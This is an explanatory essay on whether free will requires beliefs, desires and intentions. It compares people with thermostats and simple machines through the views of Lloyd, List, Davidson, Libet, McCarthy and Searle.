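# Whether free will needs mental states and intentions: comparing people with thermostats and robots

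## Free will, intention and the argument from simple machines

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control what one then does. Philosophers agree on little else about it. Some hold that it depends on mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, while others think it also requires conscious experience or a future that is not already determined. One way to test these claims is to compare people with machines, often thermostats.

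A thermostat works by feedback control. It measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the setting and, if the room is too cold, turns on the furnace to reduce the difference. The MIT engineer Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, calls it perhaps the simplest man-made "decider". It has two internal states ("too cold" and "OK") and two outputs (furnace on and furnace off). A person who feels cold and gets up to turn on the heating also senses, compares and acts, and the dispute is over what else, if anything, the person does.

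### Aboutness, intention and freedom

People who argue over comparisons between humans and simple machines often treat three separate questions as one: whether a system has states that are about something, whether it acts on intentions, and whether it has free will. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", though it has no special connection with intending to act. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, even if the believer intends nothing. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, uses "intentional state" for any state that represents, or is directed at, something beyond itself, such as a belief or a desire. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes two forms of intentionality. If someone looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog there, but there is no dog, that person is mistaken.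 If a thermometer wrongly shows 22°C, it has malfunctioned, but on Keshet's view it has not made a mistake, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who built the device and read it. Keshet calls the thermometer's aboutness "derived" and the person's "intrinsic".

An intention is a commitment to do something, and it guides action and further planning. In Keshet's example, a person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise success or failure, and can own the commitment or repudiate it. A belief about the weather does not commit anyone to doing anything, so a system could in principle have many states about the world and no intentions.

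Free will requires more than mental states that guide behaviour. O'Brien describes a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, gives up and lies down in the sun to wait. The cat's perceptions and feelings guide what she does. Even if she could not recognise that she had more than one option, and so could not deliberate between them, O'Brien would still count her as an intentional agent, meaning roughly one whose intentional states produce and guide purposeful behaviour. Philosophers who study freedom already assume that some intentional agents fall short of it, and O'Brien's examples are children, sophisticated animals and adults acting under duress.

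### The argument in steps

The case for treating people and thermostats alike runs as follows.

1. A thermostat senses, compares and acts.
2. A person does the same, with many more parts.
3. Adding more parts does not add a new kind of thing.
4. Therefore a person differs from a thermostat only in complexity.

If the argument is sound, either people and thermostats both have free will or neither does, but the argument does not establish which. Someone who is sure that people have free will can conclude that simple machines have a little of it, and someone who is sure that thermostats have none can conclude that people have none either, or at least no special kind.

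The biologist Jerry Coyne hosted the same dispute in *A reader asks a question about free will* (2013), on Why Evolution Is True. A regular reader, Ben Goren, appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Goren inferred that brains do nothing fundamentally different from other computing devices, so either all such devices have free will or people need a non-physical "ghost in the machine" to have it. Coyne added that perhaps a thermostat has free will, and that anyone who denies this must choose an arbitrary point on the scale of responsive devices at which free will begins. He advised dropping the term "free will".

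One commenter instead proposed that a computer has free will if it has an aim, takes in information, considers which of its options would best meet the aim, and can act on the result. On this view, an aircraft autopilot has a rudimentary form of free will, while a computer calculating the digits of pi has none, even if it runs on the same hardware. The commenter also identified the weak point in Goren's reasoning. Two systems can share a basic mechanism and still differ in what they can do, so the fact that one computer is calculating pi does not mean that every computer is.

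In Do the Math's *Decisions, Decisions*, the physicist Tom Murphy places electrons, storms, microbes, ants and humans on one continuum of complexity and argues that either all of them decide by the same rules or none makes "free" decisions. Murphy does distinguish living things in one way, which is that an ant's decisions affect whether it survives and reproduces, whereas a hurricane's change of course does nothing to propagate hurricanes. By that measure a thermostat is like the hurricane, since its feedback loop regulates the room and not its own survival. Murphy does not think this difference exempts the ant from physics, so it does not give the ant free will.

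### Ways to resist it

One reply is to reject the first step by denying that the thermostat has a goal. On this view, the goal of keeping the room at 20°C belongs to the householder, and the device only switches on and off. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit thermostats with simple beliefs, which the philosopher John Searle thought absurd. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of agency for AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: a thermostat falls below the minimum for being an agent because it cannot revise the setpoint it keeps. The difficulty is that people did not choose all their goals either; nobody decides to feel hungry. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent needs some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it, or at least an ability to suppress them that its immediate surroundings do not dictate.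 A person on a diet has that ability, unlike a thermostat. But this suggestion adds a further condition rather than flatly denying that the machine has goals.

Lloyd adds a different condition, the ability to model oneself. His test has four questions. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part? Can I predict my own decisions? Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will.

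The last answer has to be no because of a proof that Lloyd adapts from the theory of computation. Suppose some method could always forecast, within a fixed time limit, what any decider will decide within that limit. One could then build a decider that takes another decider's description, forecasts what that other decider will say when given its own description, and says the opposite. If this new decider were given its own description, it would have to say yes if it says no, which is a contradiction. So there is no such method, and forecasting a decision must sometimes take longer than making it.

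A thermostat fails Lloyd's test because it is too simple to model anything. A phone's operating system allocates memory and processing time to other programs and to itself, and Lloyd concludes that it seems to meet all the criteria. The test therefore distinguishes people from thermostats but not from all machines. It also concerns a system's belief that it is free, which could be false.

One can also accept the whole argument but deny that a difference "only in complexity" is too small to matter. Another comment on Coyne's blog compares free will with intelligence, which a bacterium might have in some minimal sense and a human has in a very different amount. Coyne's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs is weaker than it looks here, because children and adults differ in ways that justify treating them differently, even though no particular day turns a child into an adult. Anyone who gives this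 reply still has to explain what comes in degrees. It can't just be the number of parts, since a large sand dune has a great many parts too.

### Determinism and compatibilism

The argument is persuasive partly because of a separate worry that a mechanism of any size can do only one thing next. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time fixes all its later states. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

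In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher Christian List describes the two usual forms of compatibilism. Some compatibilists drop the requirement that a free agent could have done otherwise, and ask only that the action express the agent's own goals and character. Others keep the requirement but reinterpret it. On their reading, saying that List could have had tea instead of coffee that morning means that he would have had tea if his desires had been slightly different. List thinks both approaches weaken the ordinary idea that tea was an option for him at the time, as things stood.

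Compatibilism is nonetheless the majority view. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers received 1,758 responses to its question on free will. PhilPeople's *Free will*, the survey's page for that question, reports that 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. In the survey's comparison with 2009, the compatibilist share rose from 59% to 63%.

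Most philosophers, then, do not think determinism is what keeps a thermostat from having free will. Randomness would not give it free will either, since a thermostat that switched the furnace at random would control the temperature less well and be no freer. Lloyd points out that people toss a coin when they cannot decide, and the toss then settles the matter in their place.

### List's three conditions

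List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a checklist that applies to people, animals and machines alike. A system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions, so that (roughly) the action comes and goes with the state.

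List draws the three conditions from distinctions that judges make. A competent adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three, but a sleepwalker who causes an accident does not. A water bottle fails because it is not an agent. When a doctor taps a person's knee and the leg jumps, the person lacks causal control over the movement because a bodily process, not a mental state, explains it.

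If determinism is true, List's second condition, alternative possibilities, is the hardest to meet. List answers by distinguishing levels of description. A description of every particle in a person may leave only one possible next step. A description of the person's beliefs and desires is coarser. It fits many arrangements of particles, some of which may lead the person to choose tea and others coffee, so at the level of agency both remain possible. List argues that this openness is real, and not just ignorance, because the patterns that psychology describes are as real as those of physics. An incompatibilist can reply that the person was in only one of those arrangements, and that it led to coffee. Whether anyone meets the condition depends on who is right.

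List allows that each condition can be met by degrees, which gives those who reply that free will comes in degrees something to measure. He does not extend free will to thermostats or chess programs, because explanations that don't mention choices account for their behavior just as well.

Some philosophers find the checklist too demanding. Harry Frankfurt, and Daniel Dennett in some of his work, hold that a free agent need not have alternatives. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said of his break with Rome that he could do no other, and whose stand we still regard as free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

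More critics find List's account too weak. Libertarians such as Robert Kane require the future to be open in the world itself. Sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky hold that we have no more control over what we call choices than over reflexes. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues tie free will to consciousness, which List leaves out. Keshet requires intrinsic intentionality and an ability to take one's actions as one's own, but not indeterminism. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has this ability, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure is not exercising it.

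### Free will and moral responsibility

List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, that is, for deserving praise or blame. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, yet they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose that something can be a moral agent, in the sense of a source of good or evil actions, without free will, mental states or responsibility. It needs only to respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes, all judged at a chosen level of description. It is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. An ordinary thermostat would not qualify as a moral agent because it cannot alter its own rule. A program that learns might qualify, but that would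 not settle whether it has free will. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to how much depends on the level of description. It argues that a designer can see whether a program runs from a table it cannot modify, even if a user cannot, and that such a program is not a moral agent, so its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

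## A person who acts on an intention, and a sleepwalker

A woman reads the contract for a house, decides to buy it and signs. On another night she sleepwalks to the same table and moves a pen along the dotted line in exactly the same way. A court would presumably hold her to the first signature and not to the second. List points out that a judge who convicts someone of a premeditated crime but excuses a sleepwalker is asking about ordinary choice and control. The judge does not suppose that the criminal could break the laws of nature or chose their own character from scratch.

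The sleepwalker in this comparison is a simplified figure whose body carries out a complicated movement that she does not intend. How well real sleepwalkers fit this description is a question for sleep research. Since the two movements are the same, the difference must lie either in what caused them or in what the woman would have done in different circumstances, and philosophers have tried both explanations.

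### Davidson's causal theory

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Donald Davidson's answer, probably the most widely accepted, is a certain kind of cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Davidson held that a "primary reason" explains an action, meaning a pair of mental states: a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

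Davidson also held that the desire and belief must cause the action. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make his trip reasonable, but if he went for the haircut, only the desire and belief about the haircut explain it. Davidson argued that the pair that explains the trip is the one that caused it.

The sleepwalker may still want the house and believe that signing is the way to get it, since people keep their beliefs and desires when they fall asleep. If so, she has a reason to sign, and her hand signs, but the reason does not cause the movement. Having the right mental states is therefore not enough for intentional action.

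Later philosophers added intentions to this theory. Michael Bratman observed that someone can want clean teeth, know that this requires going to the dentist, and still not go until they form the intention to go. Davidson came to agree that intentions play a part that beliefs and desires cannot. In the usual version of the theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement.

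Davidson himself found the main difficulty. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant cause, and it shows that for an action to be intentional, the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way".

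Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the right way for an intention to cause a movement. One requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a man letting go on purpose would have worked his fingers free, while the unnerved climber's hands would have moved just as they did. Harry Frankfurt proposed that the relevant causes must guide the movement as it happens, not merely set it off. Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the definition. Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* and reports that Davidson regarded attempts to specify the right causal history as hopeless and even harmful.

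The repairs matter for the comparison with machines because guidance looks a good deal like feedback control. A thermostat adjusts what it does as the temperature changes, but the unnerved climber's hands don't adjust their hold on the rope in this way. If the thermostat is still not an agent, it must be because it lacks the desire and the belief rather than guidance.

Elizabeth Anscombe defines intentional action by the special knowledge that agents have of what they are doing, rather than by its causes. The sleepwalker does not know that she is signing anything, so her act is not intentional on this account either.

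### The difference-making test

List's condition of causal control makes the idea of a mental cause more exact. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen if things were different, are true:

1. Take the mental state away, and the action would not take place.
2. Keep the mental state but vary the circumstances a little, and the action would still take place.

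List's example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down. With the same intention in slightly different circumstances, such as a different seat or a stiff shoulder, he would still have raised it. Both counterfactuals hold, so the intention is the difference-making cause. If a neighbour had grabbed his arm and lifted it, the first counterfactual would be false, because the arm would have gone up whatever he intended. The sleepwalker's signature fails in the same way, since her hand would have moved even if she had not wanted to buy the house.

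The two counterfactuals also limit how broad or narrow a cause can be. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, imagine a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" is too broad to be the difference-making cause, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. "A dose of at least 150 mg" passes both tests.

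The test does not solve the problem of deviant causes. The climber would have kept hold of the rope if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight, and with the same desire in similar circumstances, he might well have become unnerved and let go again. List can answer that the relevant state is an intention to let go, which the climber never formed. But suppose he does intend to let go on the count of three, and horror at his decision makes his hands slip at once. The intention now makes the difference, but he still has not let go on purpose, so the test also needs something like Frankfurt's guidance.

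### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument questions whether mental states cause anything at all. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, restate it as an argument against free will:

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time, meaning a physical condition that is enough to bring it about.
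3. Mental states are not identical to physical states but supervene on them, which means that a person's mental states cannot differ unless something physical differs too.
4. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, no distinct state occurring at the same time also causes it, except in special cases such as two assassins shooting the same target at once.
5. Therefore no action is free.

Suppose the woman's intention caused her to sign. By the second premise, some physical state, presumably of her brain, was also enough to produce the signature. By the third, the intention depends on that brain state but is not identical to it. By the fourth, the brain state rules out the intention as a cause of the signature. The argument does not assume determinism, so finding that some physical events have no cause would not answer it.

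Kim himself avoided the conclusion by rejecting the third premise and identifying mental states with physical ones. List and Menzies object that different patterns of brain activity can realise the same mental state. They describe experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Since many different sequences of firing produce the same average, the same intention can occur with different activity in the individual neurons.

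List and Menzies instead reject the fourth premise, which they call the exclusion principle. Their example is a flask that breaks when the water in it boils. The exact motion of every molecule was sufficient to break the flask, but if the molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken. The exact motion therefore fails the first counterfactual, while the boiling passes both. The brain state behind a vote is too specific in the same way. Without that exact pattern of firing, the voter would probably have had the same intention through a slightly different pattern, and the arm would still have gone up.

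In other cases too, a sufficient condition for an outcome is not its cause. Taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to become pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he would not become pregnant without it either.

This reply depends on what "cause" means. Kim defended the exclusion principle with a different idea of causation, on which a cause produces its effect by exerting some power, as one billiard ball moves another. On that view, it is natural to say that the molecules produce the effect and the boiling is only a description of them. List and Menzies answer that scientists test causal claims by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, which is evidence of difference-making and not of some further power. A supporter of Kim could accept this as an account of how scientists find causes but deny that it describes what causes are. Even if the exclusion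 argument succeeded, it would not show that people are special. The states of a computer program also supervene on the computer's circuits, so neither people nor machines would have causal control.

Whether the intention alone makes the difference also depends on the brain. In *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (Nautilus, 2019), George Musser interviews List and describes two ways of setting a taxi's destination. One is a switch between Paddington and St Pancras. The other is a dial so sensitive that a slight nudge changes the destination and another changes it back. List agrees that a mental cause is like the switch. If people's actions were instead as sensitive to the exact brain state behind an intention as the taxi is to the dial, List and Menzies would count that brain state as a difference-making cause too. The intention would still be a cause as long as the person would act with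 it and would not act without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism raises a different objection. If the same state of mind can lead to different actions, as List's defence of alternative possibilities requires, then whether someone steals or refrains appears to be a matter of luck. List replies in the *Nautilus* interview that having several options is not the same as choosing at random. A rational person chooses in line with their goals, but could have chosen the other options. This answers the objection when the person's goals favour one option, but it is less clear how it applies when their goals favour the options equally.

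### Reasons-responsiveness

Compulsion shows another gap in the difference-making test. A man who compulsively washes his hands for the fortieth time in a day intends to wash them. He would not do it without that intention, and on similar occasions the same intention leads to the same result. List says that people who act out of compulsion fail his checklist, but they can hardly fail it on causal control as the two counterfactuals define it.

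John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead whether the process behind the action responds to reasons. Their theory is about the control a person needs to be morally responsible. Roughly, the process must be the person's own, and it must be one that would have led to a different action given sufficient reason. The woman with the contract would have put down the pen if she had noticed a clause that would ruin her, but the sleepwalker would have signed anyway.

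Fischer and Ravizza apply the test to the process that produces an action, which they call the mechanism, rather than to the whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example about musicians. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar instead, he would gladly switch. But Jerry Garcia, here a benevolent demon, wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate Frank if he shows any sign of stopping. Frank cannot stop, yet Jerry never has to step in, and Frank seems to be playing freely. The mechanism that actually produces the music is Frank's ordinary deliberation. To test it, we leave Jerry out and ask what that deliberation would have led to if Jimi had made his request.

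The theory is compatibilist, because a mechanism can be deterministic and still produce a different action if the reasons are different. Unlike List's account, it does not require that the person could have done otherwise in the actual situation.

Compulsion fails the test because it disconnects the action from the reasons. The man at the sink may see that his skin is bleeding and that he is late for work, and still keep washing his hands. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them. The mechanism that produces the action must allow the person to recognise a suitable range of reasons in an orderly way, but he need act on only some of them. This makes the boundary hard to draw, since even a compulsive hand-washer might stop if the house caught fire. Either he has more control than he seems to, or the theory must require more than an occasional response to an extreme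 reason. It seems more plausible that this kind of control comes in degrees.

The test concerns what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, so an unconscious process could pass it. That fits some ordinary behaviour, such as a driver who steers around a pothole while thinking about dinner. If the sleepwalker were having a vivid dream about the sea, she would be conscious of something, but she would still fail the test because she would not respond to the ruinous clause. Consciousness may matter for free will on other grounds, but anyone who thinks so has to add it as a separate condition. In *Free Will Is Real*, Horgan's interview with List, List keeps the two ideas apart and mentions companies as possible agents without consciousness.

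### Libet's experiment

Whether conscious intentions cause movements is partly an empirical question, and Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment is the best-known attempt to investigate it. Participants watched a rotating clock dial and made a simple movement whenever they felt like it. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. After moving, participants reported where the dial had been when they first felt the urge to move.

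In Libet's results, the build-up came before the reported urge, by 300 milliseconds or more according to Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. When they repeated his task, participants reported feeling the urge an average of 152 milliseconds before they moved. List and Menzies also cite work by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict, 7 to 10 seconds in advance, which of two actions people would choose.

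Many people concluded that the brain decides first and that the feeling of deciding comes afterwards. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine sets out how sceptics use this conclusion to argue against free will. They claim that people in these experiments decide unconsciously, and infer that people probably make all decisions unconsciously. Since they hold that a decision is free only if it is conscious, they conclude that people probably never decide freely. The article's author rejects both the claim about the experiments and the inference to all decisions.

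Schurger and colleagues gave a different explanation of the build-up. In their model, a movement begins when activity in the brain's movement system crosses a threshold. A constant input pushes the activity up, a leak pulls it back in proportion to its present level, and random noise moves it either way. Agreeing to take part in the experiment raises the activity closer to the threshold, and a chance fluctuation then carries it across.

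The model explains why researchers would see a gradual rise even if nobody was preparing to move. To find the readiness potential, they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. The average slopes upwards because it includes only stretches in which the activity happened to reach the threshold, and leaves out similar fluctuations that fell short. Schurger and colleagues fixed the model's settings using only how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential (r² = 0.96).

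Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction in a second experiment, in which participants had to move as soon as they heard a click that came at an unpredictable time. If the activity is always fluctuating, people should react faster when a click happens to come while it is near the threshold. As predicted, the fastest third of responses showed a larger build-up than the slowest third, even before the click. Because the participants could not predict the clicks, they could not have been preparing for them. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants said that they had been about to move anyway, to rule out clicks that coincided by chance with such movements.

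On this account, the brain commits to moving only at the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People say they feel the urge at roughly the same time, so the long gap that made Libet's result striking disappears. Schurger and colleagues say their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) adds that the build-up would still help to predict the movement even if it were a by-product.

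The model may create a new problem for free will. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) raises the question of what the decision to move now can cause if chance determines when the activity crosses the threshold. The decision may cause very little, but the instructions gave participants no reason to prefer one moment to another. Schurger and colleagues compare this with reaching for a cup of coffee while reading the newspaper. Wanting the coffee explains why you reach for it at some point, and noise may explain why you do so now and not half a second later, a difference people rarely care about.

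*The performance of mind* (2026) similarly argues that participants in the original experiment had consciously decided to move their finger before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Like Schurger and colleagues, the article accepts a gradual build-up towards a threshold, but it treats this as part of a consciously guided process, whereas they attribute it to noise. Both readings allow a role for the participants' earlier decision to take part, without which nobody would have moved.

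### If the sceptics were right

If the sceptics' reading were correct, conscious intentions would be by-products of processes that would have moved the body without them. List's first counterfactual would then be false, because the same action would happen even without the intention. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List calls this the challenge from epiphenomenalism, and accepts that it would be a massive problem for anyone who thinks free will requires mental causation. Davidson's theory would be in similar trouble, unless the unconscious processes themselves counted as beliefs, desires or intentions.

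Libet's timings do not show that intentions have no effect. An intention can have unconscious causes and still make a difference, just as boiling has a cause and still breaks the flask. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to show that the movement happens without the intention, not merely that something else happens first. The readiness potential also seems unlikely to be the real cause of the movement. As List notes in Horgan's interview, Libet accepted that people can still abandon a movement after the readiness potential has begun, an ability he called "free won't". The readiness potential can therefore occur without the action, so it appears to fail the second counterfactual.

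A finger movement with no reason behind its timing is also very different from a decision about a house. Even if the sceptics' conclusion applied to both, the woman's two signatures would still differ. A process can respond to reasons without being conscious, so the process behind the first signature could still be one that a ruinous clause would have stopped.

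## The thermostat and whether it has beliefs

The simplest room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. For each degree the room cools, the brass shrinks by about 19 millionths of its length and the steel by about 12 millionths, so the strip bends towards the brass. When it has bent far enough, it touches a metal contact and completes a circuit, which starts the furnace. The room then warms up, the strip bends back, the circuit breaks and the furnace stops. Turning the dial changes how far the strip has to bend before it touches the contact.

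If the furnace started and stopped at exactly 20°C, it would switch on and off constantly. Many thermostats prevent this with a small magnet that holds the contact shut until the strip pulls hard enough to break away. Suppose the dial is at 20°C, and the furnace starts at 19°C and stops at 21°C. If the room gains 4°C an hour with the heating on and loses 2°C an hour with it off, the furnace runs for half an hour and then stays off for an hour. With a gap of only 0.1°C between those two temperatures, it would start every four and a half minutes. Because of the gap, the furnace may be on or off when the room is at 20°C, depending on which limit the room reached last.

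Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback, because the device's effect on its surroundings comes back to it and opposes further change. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a toilet tank. When the water level falls, a float drops and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the valve shuts, so in a sense the valve closes itself.

### Purpose and feedback

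Philosophers and psychologists were discussing thermostats well before electronic computers existed. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) finds the idea that a thermostat might have a purpose in articles from 1916 and 1917 by Warren, a psychologist at Princeton, and Ralph Perry, a philosopher at Harvard. Both belonged to a group that wanted to study purpose through outward behaviour. Perry accepted that a thermostat's response offsets the change in the room's temperature, but he saw no sense in saying that it responds for the sake of that result. He thought purpose in the full sense begins with learning, when an animal tries several actions and keeps the one that works, and that only then can we call the action a means to an end.

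The best-known version of the idea came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then wrote a short paper about purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that the object adjusts its behaviour according to its remaining distance from the goal.

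Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a target-seeking torpedo, but a thermostat also fits their definition. A clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way without heading for any final position. The definition also suggested an explanation for a medical disorder. When patients with damage to the brain's cerebellum lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors moves in the same way, so Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum regulates feedback in voluntary movement. On their account, a system corrects its movement in response to its present error, so the goal does not act backwards from the future and purpose is compatible with determinism.

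The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that this definition gives purposes to too many things. Nahas reports two of his counterexamples, a roulette wheel with a weight added to it and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day. Each reaches a definite final condition and so counts as purposeful. Another of Taylor's examples was a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope. It will eventually hit the ship, and the rope pulls it back on course when something knocks it aside.

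The 1943 paper can deal with some of these cases. The broken clock receives no signals from midnight, so it is not under feedback control. The towed torpedo gets its energy from the ship, so the paper classes its behaviour as passive and therefore not purposeful. But both answers require knowing how the object works, and Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to recognise purpose from the act alone. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, identifies this "black box" approach, which looks only at inputs and outputs, as one of the critics' main targets.

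In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their approach with the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a human. The difference matters if we want to know whether anyone wanted the man dead, though it may not matter to him as he tries to get out of the way. Taylor's definition of purpose, published later that year, required a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour would bring it about. The belief could be tacit, like that of a man who sits on a chair without considering whether it will hold him. On this definition, feedback is not enough for purpose, and a thermostat has a purpose only if it can have beliefs and desires.

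### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argues that a thermostat can have beliefs. He admits that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. His thermostat has the same one-degree margins as the one described above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Each belief corresponds to a physical state of the device. When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a signal to the furnace.

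McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He also gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs:

- The beliefs should be consistent with one another, as far as possible.
- They should change in a reasonable way as new observations come in.
- Together with the goals, they should account for the machine's behaviour as an attempt to achieve those goals.
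- There should be no more of them than the behaviour requires.

The last criterion rules out beliefs for stones, which do nothing that needs explaining. The thermostat's three beliefs meet all four criteria. They don't conflict, they arise from observing the temperature, and they lead to actions that serve the goal.

McCarthy acknowledges that we can explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He thinks ascribing beliefs is most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, because we can then see which state each belief corresponds to, but most useful when we know very little about the structure. His example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When a user complains that the system will not run their job, a technician might guess that it believes the user has used up their quota, or that the job needs an unavailable resource. The technician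 can test these guesses without understanding much of the program. Even a complete listing of the program might not help, because its state at a given moment is hard to observe and a simulation could be a billion times too slow.

Even for thermostats, talk of beliefs has a small advantage, because the same three beliefs describe a model with a bimetal strip and one with an electronic sensor. McCarthy also denies that having beliefs is mainly a matter of complexity. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to it. He therefore credits the thermostat with mental states but does not accept that the number of parts is what separates it from a person.

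According to McCarthy, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and it does not understand the concept "too cold", because those words are part of our language and not of its workings. McCarthy (1983) adds in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that it does not know it is a thermostat.

A fault in McCarthy's own heating shows why these limits matter. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats mistakenly believed that the house or the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. McCarthy is happy to say that the system "tried" to turn it off and "couldn't", but he sees no reason to say that it knew it couldn't. A system with that knowledge could have reported the failure or tried something else.

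McCarthy proposes that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. The thermostat does not meet this condition because none of its three beliefs is about its own actions, but McCarthy leaves room for other kinds of intention.

### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle rejected even the three beliefs. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then so do the telephone and the adding machine. Minds would be everywhere, and a theory of mind could no longer explain what distinguishes them from thermostats and livers. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false. He acknowledges that he is asserting this without arguing for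 it.

He says that real beliefs have content that can be true or false. They also have a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it. And they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. A defender of the thermostat could claim the first two features, since "The room is too cold" can be false and the thermostat's goal has the opposite direction of fit. The other features are much harder to find in a thermostat. But it is not obvious that every belief needs them. An infant's beliefs, for example, are probably not dogmatic.

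McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replies that he never meant that all machines have beliefs. He thinks we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about it. His example is telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count single objects, he argues, but a theory of numbers would be worse without 0 and 1.

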